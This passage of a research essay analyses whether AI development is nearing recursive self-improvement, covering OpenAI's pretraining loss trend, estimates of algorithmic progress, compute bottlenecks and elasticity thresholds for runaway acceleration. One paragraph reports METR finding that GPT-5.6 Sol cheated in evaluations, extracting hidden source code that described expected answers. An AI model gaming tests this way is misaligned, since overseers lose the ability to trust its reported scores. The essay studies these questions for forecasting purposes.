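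Data would count as AI-driven if models had written, selected or cleaned it. Preparing data is probably the easiest way for a model to improve its successor's pretraining, because it can process huge amounts of text without needing new ideas about training. OpenAI's record doesn't separate such data from text that people wrote and filtered.

### A test that suits the newer models

Part of the fall may have little to do with better models. OpenAI's test text is code, and companies now train models on more code than they used to. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that this, or some other feature of the measurement, explains the curve's shape. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small.

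Some evidence counts against Ord's worry. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested 19 open models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text. Models that predicted one kind of text well usually predicted the others well too, and the choice of text hardly changed the relation between loss and general capability. But a pattern across many developers' models can't rule out that one company shifted its training towards code at a time that would distort this comparison.

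Changing the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can also distort the record. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for it. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 10 percent fewer tokens, each token carries more of the text, and the loss per token rises by 11 percent even though the model predicts the text just as well. An uncorrected switch could have hidden progress in 2024 and made the first line too flat. It would not explain the fall since February 2026, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

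### Lower loss without a jump in capability

If pretraining improved so quickly, OpenAI's models should have started to improve faster on benchmarks as well. Techkoll reports that METR sees no break at that time in the ECI or in METR's own capability index.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, as Lorica notes, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov found that among open models with equal loss, ECI scores rose 6.9 points a year, about half of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved.

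Three METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that makes good use of a long chain of reasoning can do well on a benchmark even if it predicts single tokens no better than its predecessor. OpenAI's models of 2024 and 2025 may have improved mainly in this way, and those of 2026 more through pretraining, keeping the overall rate of improvement steady. The researchers present this as a hypothesis in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its reports.

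A sevenfold change in the loss trend therefore doesn't mean that models become better researchers seven times as fast, but it does show that the model level was far from exhausted. After nearly three flat years, in which many people thought that pretraining had reached a plateau, OpenAI found a large improvement in pretraining that later models can build on. But each attempt needed a training run of months, and five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining, according to gw's dates. An agent that improves a kernel can complete thousands of rounds in that time.

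### The RSI Index and the automated intern

OpenAI has more direct evidence about AI's part in the work from the RSI Index, its internal set of AI research evaluations. GPT-5.5 scored 41.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 percent. DoNews' *GPT-5.6 Sol实现自主后训练，RSI指标超前代16.2%* (2026) reports this gain of 16.2 points.

OpenAI's tasks are internal, so outsiders can't judge how closely they resemble real research or how well a skilled person would do on them. OpenRSI, an unrelated public project building a similarly named benchmark, publishes sample tasks, the computing time for each and the human recipe the agent has to beat. One of its pretraining tasks takes 18,432 hours of chip time per run, more than Prime Intellect's agents used for all 10,000 of their speedrun experiments. If OpenAI's tasks are much smaller than that, a high score would be weak evidence about frontier training.

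Sol's behaviour in other tests is another reason for caution. METR (2026) tested Sol before release and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR used its own tasks, so this doesn't show that Sol cheated on the RSI Index, but OpenAI would have to check for cheating before anyone could accept the score as reported.

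DoNews reports that Sol has also done model-level work outside a test, by post-training Luna, a smaller model, on its own. Sol reportedly wrote the configuration, chose the chips, started the scripts and checked the results. This is close to the "automated AI research intern" that OpenAI aims to have by September 2026, since an intern can competently run a known procedure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that goal in October 2025, along with the goal of a true automated researcher by March 2028. To judge how well Sol did, OpenAI would have to compare Luna with a version its staff trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computation.

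DoNews adds that the researchers' daily output of tokens doubled once they used Sol, and that they ran more experiments. OpenAI also says that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding inference (running models that write code for its own staff) grew a hundredfold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. It may have grown from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, which would hardly affect the other users of the chips, or from 0.5 percent to 50 percent, which would leave far fewer chips for experiments. Either way, the increase measures how much OpenAI uses its agents, not what they discover.

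### What OpenAI would have to publish

Raschka asks for the same loss plot with training computation in place of dates. This would be the most useful single addition, because it would show at once whether the newer models are better for their computation or simply had more of it. OpenAI could go further and train with the old and the new recipe at both levels of computation. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

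| | Computation of 2025 | Computation of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe of 2025 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Recipe of 2026 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Computation would then account for 0.06 to 0.08 of the total fall of 0.12, and the recipe for 0.04 to 0.06, depending on which changes first. The new recipe helps more at the higher level of computation, as Davidson's scale-dependent methods would. Running the old recipe at full scale for comparison would be very expensive, but Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months anyway, and he calls on them to publish the results.

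OpenAI could separate the effects of data and algorithms by splitting the recipe into those two parts and repeating the exercise, as Patel and Han did. It would have to measure the loss on several kinds of text, preferably written after the models' training cutoffs, because testing on only one kind would favour the training data most similar to it.

None of this would show how much of the improvement came from AI. To measure that, OpenAI would need to record whether a person or a model proposed each change, then do a training run without the models' changes to see how much the loss rises. This would still miss the help that agents give to people working on their own ideas. OpenAI could estimate that help only by giving some research teams much less access to its models than others, which would slow those teams down.

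## Past algorithmic progress and its need for computing power

Older language models are better documented publicly than OpenAI's recent ones, and several groups have used those records to estimate how much of the improvement in models came from added computation and how much from better methods. The distinction matters for recursive self-improvement because an AI system with a fixed stock of chips can speed up progress only through better methods.

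### The gain that computation doesn't explain

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training computation that a given level of capability requires. If developers can match last year's best model with a third of the computation, efficiency has tripled. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they estimate how much models should have improved from added computation alone and credit the rest to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure technical progress, as the growth in output that more labour and capital don't explain. The remainder also includes everything else that helped, such as better training data.

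In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law in which the loss depends on the number of weights and the amount of training text. They then let each weight and each piece of text count for more in later years, and fitted the rate of increase to the data. By this estimate, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew almost threefold a year.

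*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used METR's time horizon, a measure that also reflects later stages of training. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human takes, that an AI agent succeeds at in half of its attempts. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled every seven months, growing about 3.3-fold a year. In two families of open models that use the same methods at several sizes, ten times the computation made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. At that rate, a 3.3-fold increase from computation alone would take about 14 times the computation. Training computation grew about fourfold a year, so better methods must have supplied the remaining factor of about 3.5.

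Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, gives a higher estimate in an essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), guessing that efficiency grows about tenfold a year across all stages of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a still higher estimate, but it measures how quickly later models match a level that others have already reached.

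| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95% interval, later data) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All stages, as far as public data allow, 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95% interval) |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | All stages | 10× | 2× to 50× (80% interval) |
| MIRI | Catching up, all stages, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | – |

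Part of the difference comes from what each estimate covers. The 3× estimate excludes post-training, and the Epoch AI essay estimates that the gains from early reasoning models were equivalent to using about ten times the computation on some benchmarks. Catch-up estimates also include gains from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training computation, but only because the teacher had already been trained. A company that wants to build the world's best model can't save computation this way.

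The data are also thin. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation. If that monthly gain continued for a year, training would become 244 million times as efficient (5¹²), which is implausible. Ho also acknowledges a serious objection from Whitfill to the 2024 method, which assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Without that assumption, growth could be as much as nine times slower.

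The intervals overlap so much that the estimates don't really contradict each other. A severalfold gain per year is plausible, but any single figure, whether 3× or 10×, is a guess.

### Small gains at small scale

If training efficiency improved 10× a year, it would improve a millionfold in six years. Ho finds this hard to believe, since GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart and use algorithms that don't look very different. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) trained small models with old and new methods to try to find out where the gains came from.

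They took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements increased the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to the Transformer, gives a factor of 21.7, but together they achieved only 7.9. Even with generous estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts networks, which they didn't test, the total gain is less than a factor of 100. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a factor of about 22,000 over the same period.

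The researchers then trained each type of network at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The trend gives a factor of about 77 at the amount of computation typical of 2017. The gains from newer components within the Transformer did not grow with scale.

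Gundlach and colleagues identify one other change whose benefit grew with scale. In 2020, Kaplan's scaling laws suggested using extra computation mostly to train larger networks. In 2022, a study of a model called Chinchilla found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the network. The two approaches perform about equally well for small models, but the Chinchilla approach gains a larger advantage as models grow.

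At 2023 levels of computation, the researchers estimate a 352-fold gain from the Transformer, a 3.7-fold gain from the new balance between training text and model size, and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else. Together, these gains make training about 3,360 times as efficient as with an LSTM, an improvement of 2.1× a year since 2012. The first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the total when counted in doublings. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the study's rates as 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at frontier scale. The lower rate fits the small experiments, since a hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5× a year.

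The small-scale result is stronger because the researchers measured most of it, while the large-scale result relies on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, and the 2023 figure assumes the trend continues to about 10²², a hundred thousand times as many. The Epoch AI essay quotes a total of more than 20,000 from an earlier version of the study, which extrapolated to 10²³ operations, so the total is very sensitive to the details. Developers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers, while almost nobody has tried to scale up LSTMs. With better settings, the LSTM might fall behind more slowly.

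Even a correct figure can mislead, because the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer every year. Its models become 63 percent more efficient each year compared with an LSTM, but stay twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. The company has discovered nothing new. It has only bought more chips, and the Transformer, invented in 2017, has a greater advantage over the LSTM when both use more computing power.

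The 2× figure for mixture-of-experts networks is uncertain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which this advantage also grows with computation, reaching 7× in one and 20× in the other. If those studies are right, even more of past progress depended on scale.

### Better algorithms on a fixed amount of computation

Most estimates assume that capability depends on algorithms multiplied by computation, so that better algorithms can always replace missing chips. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case of scale dependence:

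*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is the training computation, and min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two.

| Algorithms (*A*) | Computation (*T*) | Capability (*C*) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 200 | 40,000 |

With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it above 100 has no effect. Beyond that point, an AI system could keep inventing better algorithms, but its successors would be no more capable until someone supplied more computation.

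The evidence supports only a milder version of this claim, that without growth in computation, progress would have been much slower but would not have stopped. Using the earlier figures from Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as computation grew, and would have doubled about every 13 months with training runs fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. However, nearly all the progress at that fixed size comes from the Transformer, a single discovery that an AI system would have to match with a new one.

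In reply to the whole argument, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found scale-dependent methods because computation was growing. A company that expects ten times as many chips in two years has much more reason to look for methods that will work well on them than to perfect small training runs. It also can't test a method that needs chips nobody has yet. If computation stopped growing, researchers or AI systems would look for ways to get more from the chips they had, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

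This reply weakens the case for a hard limit, but it doesn't show that there are good methods that work with a fixed amount of computing power. Ho suspects such methods are hard to find, since otherwise people would have found more already. Academic laboratories have worked with tight limits on computing power for years, and the small-scale gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured are modest. An AI system might search more thoroughly, but past progress is a poor guide to how much there is to find.

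Forethought adds that the level at which computing power stops growing could matter. If larger training runs make new kinds of algorithm useful, a company whose computing power stopped growing at a very large scale might still have many of them to discover. The dependence of algorithmic progress on scale can therefore make rapid progress on fixed chips seem either less or more likely.

### Progress through better data

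Some of the progress counted as algorithmic in these estimates may come from data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the open model Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs far better, almost entirely because of its training data. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's also included huge amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which resemble the tests people use to compare models.

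Millidge argues from experience and says the essay offers no detailed evidence, but proposes the kind of test that Patel and Han later ran. In that test, newer data helped more than newer recipes. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for larger models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. They also think newer recipes mainly helped by making very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models can't measure.

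If better data can replace computation, a fixed stock of chips is less of an obstacle. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han quote, points out that agents could do much of the work of improving data, since choosing between two data sets mostly means training on both and comparing results. But most of the data sets in the experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages, which can't be filtered indefinitely.

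New data often comes from people. Millidge estimates that two training-data suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI developers who pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write examples. Progress that depends on those experts isn't self-sustaining. Millidge also takes the need for so many examples as a sign that models still lack an essential ability to learn. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow acceleration but not stop it. It addresses the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which could take years to collect.

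### Whether more researchers can replace experiments

A shortage of chips would matter less if AI researchers could choose and design experiments well enough to need only a few.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence of such a trade-off between computing power and researchers in data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 yearly observations, from between 2014 and 2024, cover staff numbers, wages, computing power and chip prices. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years, so if the two can replace each other, companies should have bought much more computation per researcher.

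The elasticity of substitution measures how much a company shifts between computation and researchers when their relative price changes. At an elasticity of 2, a 1 percent fall in the price of computation relative to wages leads the company to use 2 percent more computation per researcher. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes. Near zero, they are needed in nearly fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers, where a company with ten trucks gains nothing from an eleventh driver.

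Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. When they measured research compute directly, the estimate was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. They also measured compute as the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its latest models. These experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, because models grew faster than the price of computation fell. This estimate was −0.10, effectively zero, which means that extra researchers add nothing without more frontier experiments.

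Which estimate is more relevant depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. If they can, the first is more relevant, and AI researchers could achieve a lot on a fixed stock of chips. But Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, says that many ideas "look good at small scale" and then disappoint at large scale. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a method may also look unremarkable in a small run but turn out to be the best in a large one.

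Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate because it holds constant the number of frontier experiments a company could run, so the data contain no example of what happens when that number rises or falls.

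A later estimate also differs greatly from the assumed third. Cunningham and colleagues cite Josh You of Epoch AI, who estimates that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for the final training runs of released models. Others have found similar proportions at Chinese companies. These proportions suggest companies find experiments very valuable, but they don't show how well companies would manage with fewer experiments and much more labour.

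An AI company could test whether compute is the main limit on its research by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues propose this and two cheaper versions. In one, the company varies the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people. In the other, it asks research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If managers expected nearly as much progress from doubling the researchers as from doubling both, that would suggest that compute is not the main limit. Managers may be wrong, but a survey would take only a few days and would use knowledge that outsiders lack. To test scale dependence, someone would also have to repeat Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with far larger models, which only a few organisations can afford.

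### What could slow the growth of computing power

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, though several things could slow this growth.

Chips do more work per watt each year, but the improvement is less than 3.3-fold. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, a company that multiplies its computing power by 3.3 each year needs about 2.4 times as much electricity each year. A company that starts with 2 gigawatts would need 26 gigawatts three years later. OpenAI's planned 10 gigawatts of custom chips would cover well under half of that.

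**Chip supply.** The shortage of advanced packaging that may hold back Jalapeño affects other AI chips too.

**Capital.** AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues note that investors still finance most of the spending. Spending therefore depends on investors' expectations and can fall before revenue does. The size of the economy also limits it. Annual spending of $100 billion that triples every year would reach $24 trillion after five years, most of US economic output.

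In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States. Projects cancelled there over three years totalled $85 billion, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Some of these projects may move elsewhere, which would only delay the computing power.

According to 2025 press reports, OpenAI projects that its computing power will grow more slowly from about 2028. If that happens, Whitfill and colleagues expect AI agents to reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, they expect agents to reach it seven years later than the old trend suggests.

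These delays follow from the strong assumption that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms. If that is true, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon, and no amount of AI labour can make up for the loss. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, growth of the time horizon still falls by about 45 percent.

Recent progress fits this model poorly. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* points out that time horizons grew faster in 2024 and 2025, although growth in spending on computation did not speed up. METR also measured an acceleration at Anthropic without faster growth in training compute. So progress is not strictly proportional to computation. But Anthropic's computing power was still growing in that period, and nobody has yet observed a leading AI company having to make progress without any new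 chips.

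## The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

An AI company that stopped adding chips and staff could keep accelerating its progress only if each improvement helped enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of making the next one. Cunningham and colleagues express this condition mathematically and estimate, very roughly, how close AI development is to meeting it.

### From one loop to two

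They begin with a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in which people do all the research. The speed of progress depends on the number of researchers and on what they have already discovered. Earlier discoveries can help, as when a better programming tool speeds up all later work, but they also use up the easy ideas. An elasticity measures the net effect as the percentage by which progress speeds up when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent and the number of researchers stays the same.

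Growth accelerates only if the elasticity is above 1. If efficiency is 100 and gains 6 a month, it is growing by 6 percent a month. At 200, it has to gain 12 a month to keep growing at that rate, so progress must double when efficiency doubles, which is an elasticity of 1. Economists have found elasticities well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which is why steady growth there has taken ever more research effort. Estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below 1 as long as people do all the work.

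AI adds a second loop. Better algorithms produce more capable models from the same training computation, and more capable models help to find the next algorithms. To get the strength of this loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along it. The total elasticity is then

*E* = *s* + *c* × *p*

Acceleration is self-sustaining if *E* = *s* + *cp* is greater than 1. Here *s* is the direct effect of existing algorithms on progress, *c* is the percentage by which capabilities rise when efficiency rises by 1 percent, and *p* is the percentage by which progress speeds up when capabilities rise by 1 percent. With *s* at 0.5, *c* at 2 and *p* at 0.15, *E* is 0.8. If AI systems became twice as useful for research, *p* would rise to 0.3 and *E* to 1.1, even though the direct loop (0.5) and the loop through capabilities (0.6) would each be below 1.

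The table shows how the total elasticity, E, affects doubling times for a technology whose first doubling takes 12 months. Each doubling takes 2¹⁻ᴱ times as long as the one before.

| Total elasticity | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 41.8 months | 20.2 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

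Progress can continue even when the condition fails. At 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last, but ten doublings still make the technology about a thousand times better. At 1.2, each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the last. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years, which is an intelligence explosion in the formal sense.

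In practice, the elasticities will change as AI improves. If the number of AI researchers grows but the supply of chips for their experiments doesn't, each further gain in capability will speed up progress less, and *E* can drop back below 1. Cunningham and colleagues think such temporary spurts of acceleration are likely and would still be notable.

### The calibration

To use historical data, they combine human researchers, AI agents and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort. If progress speeds up by *q* percent when effort rises by 1 percent, and effort rises by *h* percent when capabilities rise by 1 percent, then *p* is *q* × *h*. Subtracting *s* from both sides of the condition and dividing by 1 − *s* gives

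*r* × *h* × *c* > 1, with *r* = *q*/(1 − *s*)

When progress is steady, the return to research, *r*, equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. According to a 2024 estimate, the algorithmic efficiency of pretraining tripled every year. Staff and experimental compute also roughly tripled every year, so *r* is about 1.

To estimate *c*, they treat each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as an equal proportional step in capability and compare models' scores with their training computation. This gives a value of about 6.5, so doubling the computation adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

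The threshold for *h* is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15 percent more research effort per ECI point. That means each doubling of algorithmic efficiency must at least double research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity in spring 2026. That gives ln(4)/16, or about 9 percent per point, well short of the 15 percent threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

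### How firm the 9 and the 15 percent are

In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved. The table repeats the calculation with other estimates of past algorithmic progress, assuming that research effort tripled each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point | Gain needed over 16 points |
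|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (pretraining, small scale) | 0.37 | 42% | 790× |
| 2.5× (pretraining, frontier scale) | 0.83 | 18% | 19× |
| 3× (used in the calibration) | 1.00 | 15% | 12× |
| 3.5× (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 13% | 9× |
| 10× (all stages, Anson Ho's guess) | 2.10 | 7% | 3× |

With the highest estimate, 9 percent per point would be enough, so the conclusion reverses. With the lowest estimate, which may be the most relevant for a company that can't enlarge its training runs, the condition is far from being met.

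Research effort may also have more than tripled. Cunningham and colleagues left out the growth in computing power for AI agents because they think agents were still a small part of research spending. But OpenAI reported a hundredfold rise in the share of its research compute that goes to internal coding inference. If agents made up 10 percent of research spending and their computing power grew a hundredfold in a year, research effort would have grown by a factor of 4.3. The same progress would then have taken more effort, and the threshold would be about 20 percent.

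The estimate of 9 percent per point is probably too high as an average. Anthropic's staff may have overestimated their gain, and labour is only part of research effort. If labour counts for half, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles effort, which is 4 percent per point. The staff's fourfold estimate was also for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the distance to Opus 4.8.

The same quantity can also be estimated without surveys. If a company divides its budget well, the share it spends on each input reflects how much that input contributes. Older estimates suggest that one more ECI point is worth about 15 to 30 percent more copies of the same agent. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes to running agents gives the gain in research effort per point. For this gain to reach 15 percent, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on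 running agents, and at the lower estimate even the whole budget would fall slightly short. No company has published this share, and the estimates combine two studies that used different tasks and models.

But the gain from the latest point could be very different from the average over all 16. If each of the first eight points added only 2 percent to research effort, each of the last eight must have added about 15 percent to produce the same fourfold gain. The average would still be 9 percent, but the condition would be met now. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

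Evidence since September supports such a rise. In October, informal polls at Anthropic put the gain from its best internal model at twelvefold, three times the spring figure. Up to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models had gained roughly one ECI point a month. At that rate, they would have gained about seven points between the polls, and a tripling over seven points is 16 percent per point, just above the threshold. If labour is half of research effort, the figure would be 8 percent. It would also be lower if the models gained more than seven points, which is likely given the acceleration that METR measured. Because the polls were not designed to be compared, they give a reason to doubt that the figure is still 9 percent but do not provide a new estimate.

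Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines each link in the loop and reaches a similar view. Davidson now thinks the link from ECI scores to research labour is much stronger than it had seemed, because two years' worth of ordinary progress on the index brought a very large increase in labour. The link from research effort back to capabilities looks a bit stronger, and Davidson revised the link from labour to total research effort only slightly upward. Anthropic's progress is evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labour is nearly useless without faster growth in computing power, but it doesn't test the more moderate view that a chip shortage would cap the speedup at several times today's pace.

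### Loops through inference and revenue

The calibration covers only the loop through training algorithms. AI can also make inference more efficient, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with its kernels, which lets a company run more agents on the same chips. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop adds to the first and could push the total past the threshold. They think the second loop is currently weak because METR's agents gained little on the NanoGPT speedrun from spending beyond a few thousand dollars.

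A slower loop runs through money. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these make the next models better. Tom Davidson and colleagues worked out the general condition for such linked loops in an April 2026 working paper, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. The strengths of three channels have to add up to more than 1:

- the loop through algorithms
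- revenue that pays for training compute and data
- revenue that pays for experiments and for running AI researchers

Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated this version of the condition, but their other numbers allow a rough estimate. The loop through algorithms has a strength of about 0.56 (0.087 × 6.5), which leaves a gap of 0.44. Training compute alone would close the gap if each ECI point raised revenue by about 7 percent, or threefold over 16 points. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. On these figures, the economic loop would be more than strong enough to close the gap.

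This calculation is too generous. Revenue also grows because customers find uses for existing models, and that growth would continue for a while if models stopped improving. The growth rate is also rising partly because the calculation adds companies together. According to Todd, OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share of the total increases, even if neither company's own growth rate does.

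The calculation also assumes that the price of chips stays the same no matter how many the companies buy. One company can get more chips by outbidding others, but the whole industry can't buy more than the factories make. If it tries to, some of the extra revenue will go toward higher prices instead of more chips.

The loop has hardly begun in the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

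Unlike acceleration on a fixed stock of chips, acceleration through revenue would depend on investors and on new factories and power stations, so it could not go much faster than people can build them.

### The reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at nearly the same condition from the mathematics of stability. Burtsev defines a reproduction number, similar to the one for an infectious disease:

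*R* = *χa*/*σ*

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI capability could raise later research productivity, *χ* is the fraction of that gain that survives the development process, and *σ* is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle if *R* is above 1, and the effect dies away if *R* is below 1. Waiting weeks for a human to review code lowers *χ*, but a company can keep human reviewers and still have a high *χ* if they review quickly.

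Burtsev's model adds the delay before an improvement leads to better research. Even with unlimited research speed within each cycle, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most a factor of *R* per cycle. If *R* is 1.2, the effect takes at least 23 months to double with a six-month cycle, but could double in less than four months with a one-month cycle. A harness that an agent can replace within minutes therefore has an advantage over a training recipe that takes months to test, even if both have the same reproduction number.

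In this model, a runaway could also end by itself. In Burtsev's main example, capability *x* runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current research paradigm, and difficulty rises as *σ* = 2/(1 − *x*). If *χa* stays at 5, *R* starts at 2.5, falls to 1.25 halfway to the limit and drops below 1 past *x* = 0.6. Progress continues after that, but improvements no longer amplify each other. A major scientific advance could move the limit and restart the runaway.

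Several laboratories can be above the threshold together even when none is above it alone. For example, each improvement at either of two laboratories might lead to 0.7 of a further improvement there and 0.4 at the other through publications, shared tools and staff who change jobs. One improvement would then produce 1.1 in the next round and 1.21 in the one after. Measuring a single company would miss this effect.

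Fast progress is also poor evidence that the reproduction number is above 1, because more money, chips and people can speed up research without changing that number. Observers can miss a process that has only just crossed the threshold, because it looks like ordinary growth at first.

### Cotra's extrapolation

METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, which is what one would expect from a loop well below the threshold. In a loop with a strength of 0.56, every 1 percent of progress produces another 0.56 percent, then 56 percent of that, and so on, for a total of 2.3 percent including the original 1 percent. As long as staff and chips keep growing at their old rates, such a loop would gradually raise the pace of progress to about 2.3 times what it was and then hold it there.

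Cotra starts from the estimate that Anthropic's researchers must now be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Cotra expects this factor to keep growing as the models improve, with each increase speeding up work on the next model. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra argues, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

Cotra's tenfold figure is consistent with the calibration. Cotra's model weights labour and experimental compute equally, so ten times the labour amounts to 3.2 times the research effort. That is a gain of 7 percent per point over 16 ECI points, even less than Cunningham and colleagues' estimate.

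The two differ in what they assume about the next points. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate is an average over the past, and if it stays constant, the acceleration levels off. Cotra's extrapolation requires each further point to add more than about 15 percent to research effort, for long enough to matter. If labour makes up half of that effort, researchers would have to work about 36 percent faster with every point. If their speedup is tenfold now, it would have to reach 46-fold after five points and more than 200-fold after ten.

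The gains in the two polls at Anthropic fall somewhat short of that rate, which would have turned the spring's fourfold gain into a 34-fold gain after seven points. But AI systems that took over whole parts of the research, rather than helping people with them, could bring much larger jumps. Cotra's scenario is possible, but the link between capability and research effort would have to become considerably stronger than the public evidence shows.

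### Forecasts of automated AI research

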